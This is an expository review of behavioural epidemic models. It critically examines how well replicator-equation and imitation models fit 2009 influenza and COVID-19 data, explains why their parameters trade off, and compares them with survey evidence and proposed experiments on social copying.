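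The imitation model gives a reproduction number of 1.24 while people are careful and 1.48 once they behave normally. About 10% of Italians were already immune, so each case infected an average of 1.12 others in the first phase and 1.33 in the second. At these rates, infections double roughly every 15 days at first and every five days later.

An ordinary SIR model could not reproduce both phases, but one whose transmission rate jumps by 20% in mid-October could. Its fitted rates imply almost the same pair of reproduction numbers, 1.24 and 1.49. These numbers therefore come from the two growth rates rather than from any particular theory of behaviour.

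Poletti and colleagues prefer the imitation model because it offers an explanation for the jump. However, it requires seven fitted parameters instead of five, with only 14 weekly figures to fit. Under the AICc, the two extra parameters would be justified only if they reduced the squared errors by about two thirds. Colder weather or more time indoors might also have raised transmission in October.

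Poletti and colleagues also had to assume several other values. They set the average time between successive infections to 2.5 days, the initially susceptible share to 90%, and the parameter m, which determines the threshold, to 0.1. Their 2011 article is contradictory about how many people behave normally at the start. They write that almost the whole population does, but in the equations they define x as the share who behave normally and set it to one in 100 million. They use the same definition and number in their 2013 chapter.

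Solving the equations shows that the sentence must be wrong. If one person in 100 million behaves normally at first, normal behaviour takes over after about 25 days, close to the date of the jump in the data. If almost everybody behaves normally at first, no more than about 2% ever take precautions, and there is only one growth phase. So in the model, practically all Italians were cautious when schools reopened. One in 100 million is less than one person in Italy, but starting with one in 10,000 would make the change only two or three days earlier.

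The fitted values also show that the epidemic itself has little influence on behaviour in this model. Perceived prevalence starts at 10.5 and the threshold is 10, on a scale where 1 would be the entire population. The variable works better as an index of alarm, since values above 1 can't be literal estimates of prevalence. During the first 25 days, new infections add less than 0.03 to this index, while forgetting removes about 1.2. The fit is therefore weak evidence for the feedback between infections and payoffs.

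### Evidence from pharmacies and doctors

Antiviral sales, which were not used to fit the model, give it some support. Poletti and colleagues compared these sales with the number of flu cases. Until mid-October, people bought more antivirals than the cases would explain, and after that sales and cases moved together. The excess ended at about the time when people in the model relax their precautions. Painkiller sales did not follow this pattern, so a general rise in illness is an unlikely explanation, but an information campaign about antivirals may have increased their sales.

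Worry could also distort the case figures, because anxious people see a doctor sooner. Poletti and colleagues tested whether changes in reporting alone could explain the slow early growth. Reporting changes alone could not explain it, because doctors would have had to report extremely large shares of cases in the first weeks, sometimes more than 100%.

An SIR model that ignores the early caution, with transmission set at its later level from the start, predicts the peak four weeks too soon. But Poletti and colleagues did not think their own model was ready for real-time use either, because too little was known about plausible values of its behavioural parameters. Faster imitation or a longer memory made no relevant difference to its results, so the Italian data suggest that people switched behaviour quickly but are not enough to estimate the speed.

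### Why the parameters trade off

The replicator equation itself explains part of this difficulty. Let a be the amount by which the payoff difference rises per unit of prevalence, and k the cost of precautions. The logarithm of the odds of compliance then changes at the rate

κaI − κk.

Even perfect records of compliance and prevalence would determine only the products κa and κk, not the separate values of the imitation rate κ, the perceived harm a and the perceived cost k. In the running example, κ is 0.5, a is 40 and k is 2, so the products are 20 and 1. A population that imitates twice as fast but perceives half the harm and half the cost would behave identically. Only the threshold, k/a, can be estimated without knowing how fast people imitate.

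Compliance is often unknown, which makes more parameters interchangeable. A lower starting level of compliance can offset faster imitation. If κD doubles, compliance rises from 0.01% to 50% of the population in the time it would otherwise take to rise from 1% to 50%. Likewise, half of the population taking perfect precautions can reduce transmission as much as everyone taking precautions that work half the time.

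The problem is worse if costs or fears can change freely. For any smooth course of compliance between zero and 100%, a modeller can calculate a cost curve that makes the replicator equation reproduce it exactly, so no such data could refute the equation. The equation becomes testable only if the modeller restricts the curve, as Bauch and Bhattacharyya did, or measures costs and fears separately.

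Different causes can thus look alike in infection data. If people drop their precautions, for example, there are several possible explanations:

| Explanation | Change in the model | Data that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Less infection | Prevalence falls below the threshold | Frequent measurements of prevalence and compliance |
| Less fear | a falls | Surveys of perceived risk |
| Fatigue | k rises the longer people comply | Repeated interviews with the same people |
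| End of a mandate | The penalty for normal behaviour disappears | Regions that end the rule at different times |

Habit and slow imitation can both hide all of these changes for a while, because people may keep up precautions that are no longer worthwhile.

### Comparing models of COVID-19

Many COVID-19 models did not address these questions because they took behaviour from data or left it out. *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024* (Bagaforo, Dupas and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of 105 models included behaviour, most often by adjusting transmission or contact rates. *Formulating human risk response in epidemic models* (2024) distinguishes models that impose different values for different periods from those in which behaviour changes in response to the state of the epidemic. The SIR model with a jump in October belongs to the first type.

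Models that allow for behaviour change usually fit epidemic data better. In *The Paradox of Neglecting Changes in Behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) found that three behavioural variants of a model fitted data from 30 locations substantially better than a version with constant transmission. They also proved that, for a given R0, a model with constant transmission overestimates total infections if deaths make people reduce transmission. These results are evidence that behaviour matters, but they don't show how people decide what to do.

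Gozzi and colleagues compared three behavioural models using weekly deaths from the first COVID-19 wave in nine regions, including London, Bogotá, Jakarta and New York. The first takes changes in contacts from Google's mobility data. In the second, which they call compartmental, susceptible people become cautious at a rate that rises with reported deaths, and relax faster when fewer people are cautious. The third reduces transmission as recent and total deaths increase.

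| Model | Regions where it is the most probable | Forecast error relative to a naive forecast | Estimated R0 in Santiago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility data | 5 | 0.67 | 4.20 |
| Compartmental | 4 | 0.64 | 1.87 |
| Transmission falls with deaths | 0 | 0.83 | 1.77 |

The second column uses the Bayesian information criterion, which also penalises extra parameters. The naive forecast in the third column assumes that deaths stay at their latest level. A value below 1 means the model did better than this forecast over the following four weeks.

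No model was best in every region. The compartmental model had the lowest average error in seven regions, but the other two better reproduced the timing and height of the peaks. Mobility data were particularly weak in Bogotá and Gauteng, where people reduced their movements in response to the global emergency before the local epidemic had grown much. Combining the three models usually gave better forecasts than any one alone.

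None of these is a replicator model, because people in them do not compare payoffs and can become cautious without seeing anyone else do so. In the compartmental model, the rate at which people relax depends on what others do, which resembles social influence, but relaxing does not have to make them better off. The comparison therefore supports the general idea that a simple feedback rule can forecast as well as detailed mobility data, but it does not show how well a replicator model would forecast.

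The estimates for Santiago also show that a good fit to deaths does not establish how much behaviour reduced transmission. The models reproduced deaths with broadly similar accuracy, but their estimates of how contagious the virus was differed by more than a factor of two. An R0 of 4.2 implies that behaviour prevented far more transmission than an R0 of 1.8 does. Gozzi and colleagues found no sign that the parameters within each model were impossible to estimate over the ranges they explored. The difference comes from the choice of model, so more precise estimates within a single model would not resolve it.

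### Forecasting with the replicator equation

Hong and colleagues combined the replicator equation with an SEIR model and fitted the result to COVID-19 hospital data from Texas, California, Colorado and Arizona. They estimated infections by assuming that 7% of infected people were in hospital about nine days later. They inferred compliance, a hidden variable in the model, only from its effect on infections.

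The payoff difference depends on four numbers, which measure how much better or worse off a person is by complying when others comply and when they do not, each with no disease and at 5% prevalence. Hong and colleagues fitted these numbers to the first 90, 120 or 150 days of data from a chosen start date, then predicted later infections. For comparison, they used a seasonal SEIR model in which nobody ever takes precautions.

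With 120 days of data, the replicator model's typical error in Texas, Arizona and California was 34–56% lower than that of the model without behaviour over the next 60 days, and 31–50% lower over 90 days. In Colorado, the two models were about equally accurate over 60 days, and the model without behaviour was slightly better over 90 days. Seasonal changes in transmission were enough to produce another wave there.

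These are real improvements, but a model with no behaviour is easy to improve on. The replicator model has four behavioural parameters that can adapt to recent data, while the seasonal model has none. A model that estimated the current transmission rate and kept it constant might also have improved the forecasts. Testing whether imitation adds anything would require comparing the replicator model with models such as those of Gozzi and colleagues.

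Hong and colleagues also tested whether they could recover known payoffs from simulated epidemics. The fits were almost equally close in all six scenarios, with typical errors differing by only about 5%. The estimated payoffs were nearly correct in four scenarios. In the other two, where people have no lasting reason to comply even at high prevalence, the errors in the four payoffs totalled 3.0 and 3.6, compared with totals of only 4.6 and 4.2 for the absolute values of the true payoffs. The errors are probably this large because compliance soon becomes so rare that the payoffs have little effect on the infection data.

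The estimates for the four states are also unstable. In Texas, the estimated benefit of complying when others do, at 5% prevalence, was +1.3 with 90 days of data, −0.2 with 120 and +0.5 with 150. With 150 days of data, Colorado's estimated payoffs at that prevalence were roughly 70 to 110 times as large as those in the other states. Larger payoffs make people switch faster in the replicator equation, so these estimates imply that Coloradans reacted far faster than Texans. It seems more likely that the model could keep infections flat only with extreme values.

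Mandates could also explain the shifts. The model has no separate term for stay-at-home orders or mask rules, so their effects appear as changes in payoffs. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding policies to the model in future work. Until then, the fitted payoffs are a useful summary of a population's behaviour but don't measure its preferences.

### Adding data on behaviour

Fitting a model to behaviour and infections together makes it harder for one error to offset another. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan did this for eight countries in *A Simultaneous Simulation of Human Behavior Dynamics and Epidemic Spread*. Their COVID-19 model includes responses to risk, changes in policy, fatigue and learning, and it reproduces deaths, mobility, fatigue and policy at the same time. Matching four kinds of data is much harder than matching deaths alone. But the model also has several behavioural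 mechanisms, and the named ones do not include payoff-based imitation.

*Data-informed parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models* used simulations to test the accuracy of parameter estimates at different stages of a pandemic, and found that early estimates of behavioural parameters are biased. According to *Essays on Behavioral Epidemic Modeling*, a dissertation, reliable estimates need data from at least one full wave, but a government needs to know how people will respond before the first wave is over. The whooping cough forecasts are consistent with the dissertation's claim, since they became useful only after the first large epidemic.

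Movement data from US counties suggest that people responded to both infection risk and mandates. *Private Choices in Public Health* reports that people went out less when local deaths rose, especially to non-essential places where they would have many contacts. Mandates often amplified this voluntary response instead of replacing it. A model would therefore overestimate voluntary caution if it attributed the whole reduction to payoffs from infection risk, and underestimate it if it attributed the whole reduction to mandates.

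### What people report about risk and precautions

Unlike infection data, surveys can show whether people take more precautions when they think their risk is higher. Ibuka, Chapman and colleagues (2010), in *The dynamics of risk perceptions and precautionary behavior*, surveyed 1,290 American adults during the first month of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. As cases rose, respondents increasingly expected to come into contact with the virus, but they became less interested in vaccines and preventive drugs and looked for less information. The share who stayed at home or changed their plans showed no clear trend.

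This could still be consistent with the payoff models, because people also came to expect fewer deaths, and payoffs depend on the probability of infection multiplied by the harm it causes. If the expected harm fell faster than the probability rose, the models would predict falling interest in vaccination. Media coverage also declined, from 408 newspaper articles on 30 April to 22 on 25 May, and people's interest in preventive measures fell with it, although the correlation was weak.

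The differences between states are harder to reconcile with payoffs. People in states with more cases per head thought infection more likely, but were no more interested in drugs or vaccines and took no more precautions. Perhaps the risk in every state was below the level at which people would act. Only 2% had stayed home from work and 5% had changed social plans, so Ibuka and colleagues had few cautious people to compare between states. They also interviewed different people each day, so they could not observe anyone changing their behaviour.

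*Data informed epidemiological-behavioural modelling* (Proverbio, Tessarin and Giordano, 2024) used a much larger source, daily Facebook surveys from 2020 to 2022, to examine mask wearing in Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom between May 2021 and June 2022. The share of people who wore masks closely followed the strictness of mask rules, and was more strongly related to the belief that masks work than to worry about catching COVID-19. Signs of fatigue appeared only when governments had already lifted the strictest rules and infections were falling.

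These relationships fit a broad definition of payoffs, since a fine makes it more costly to go without a mask, and people who think masks are useless expect no benefit from wearing one. They fit less well with models in which the payoff difference depends on prevalence alone. However, Proverbio and colleagues compared the variables one pair at a time, and rules, news coverage and beliefs all changed together during the pandemic, so the survey cannot show which of them made people wear masks.

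In the same data, Proverbio and colleagues found that mask wearing and infections changed on similar time scales. The common assumption that behaviour changes much faster or much more slowly than the epidemic makes models easier to analyse, but it may be unrealistic, at least for masks in these countries.

### How to test copying directly

Frequent surveys could test a prediction of the replicator equation. If prevalence is the only influence that changes, the weekly change in the log odds of compliance should form a straight line when plotted against prevalence. At a given prevalence, it should not depend on how many people already comply.

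Other rules give a different result, particularly when precautions are rare. Suppose 1% of people comply and prevalence is 10% in the running example. Under imitation, compliance rises only to about 2.7% in the first week. If people instead reconsidered once a week on average and nearly always chose the better option, more than half would comply by the end of that week. It would therefore be useful to collect data when a new precaution is introduced without a mandate.

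Experiments can separate the effects of payoffs and copying more cleanly because the researcher controls both. The Malawi study randomly changed what people knew about the risk of HIV, so it tested how beliefs affect behaviour, but not whether people copy one another. A laboratory or online game could hold the payoffs constant and vary how many cautious people each participant sees. Under the imitation rule, participants who see half of the others taking precautions should switch to taking them five times as often as participants who see a tenth doing so. If people choose the option with the higher payoff, both groups should switch equally often.
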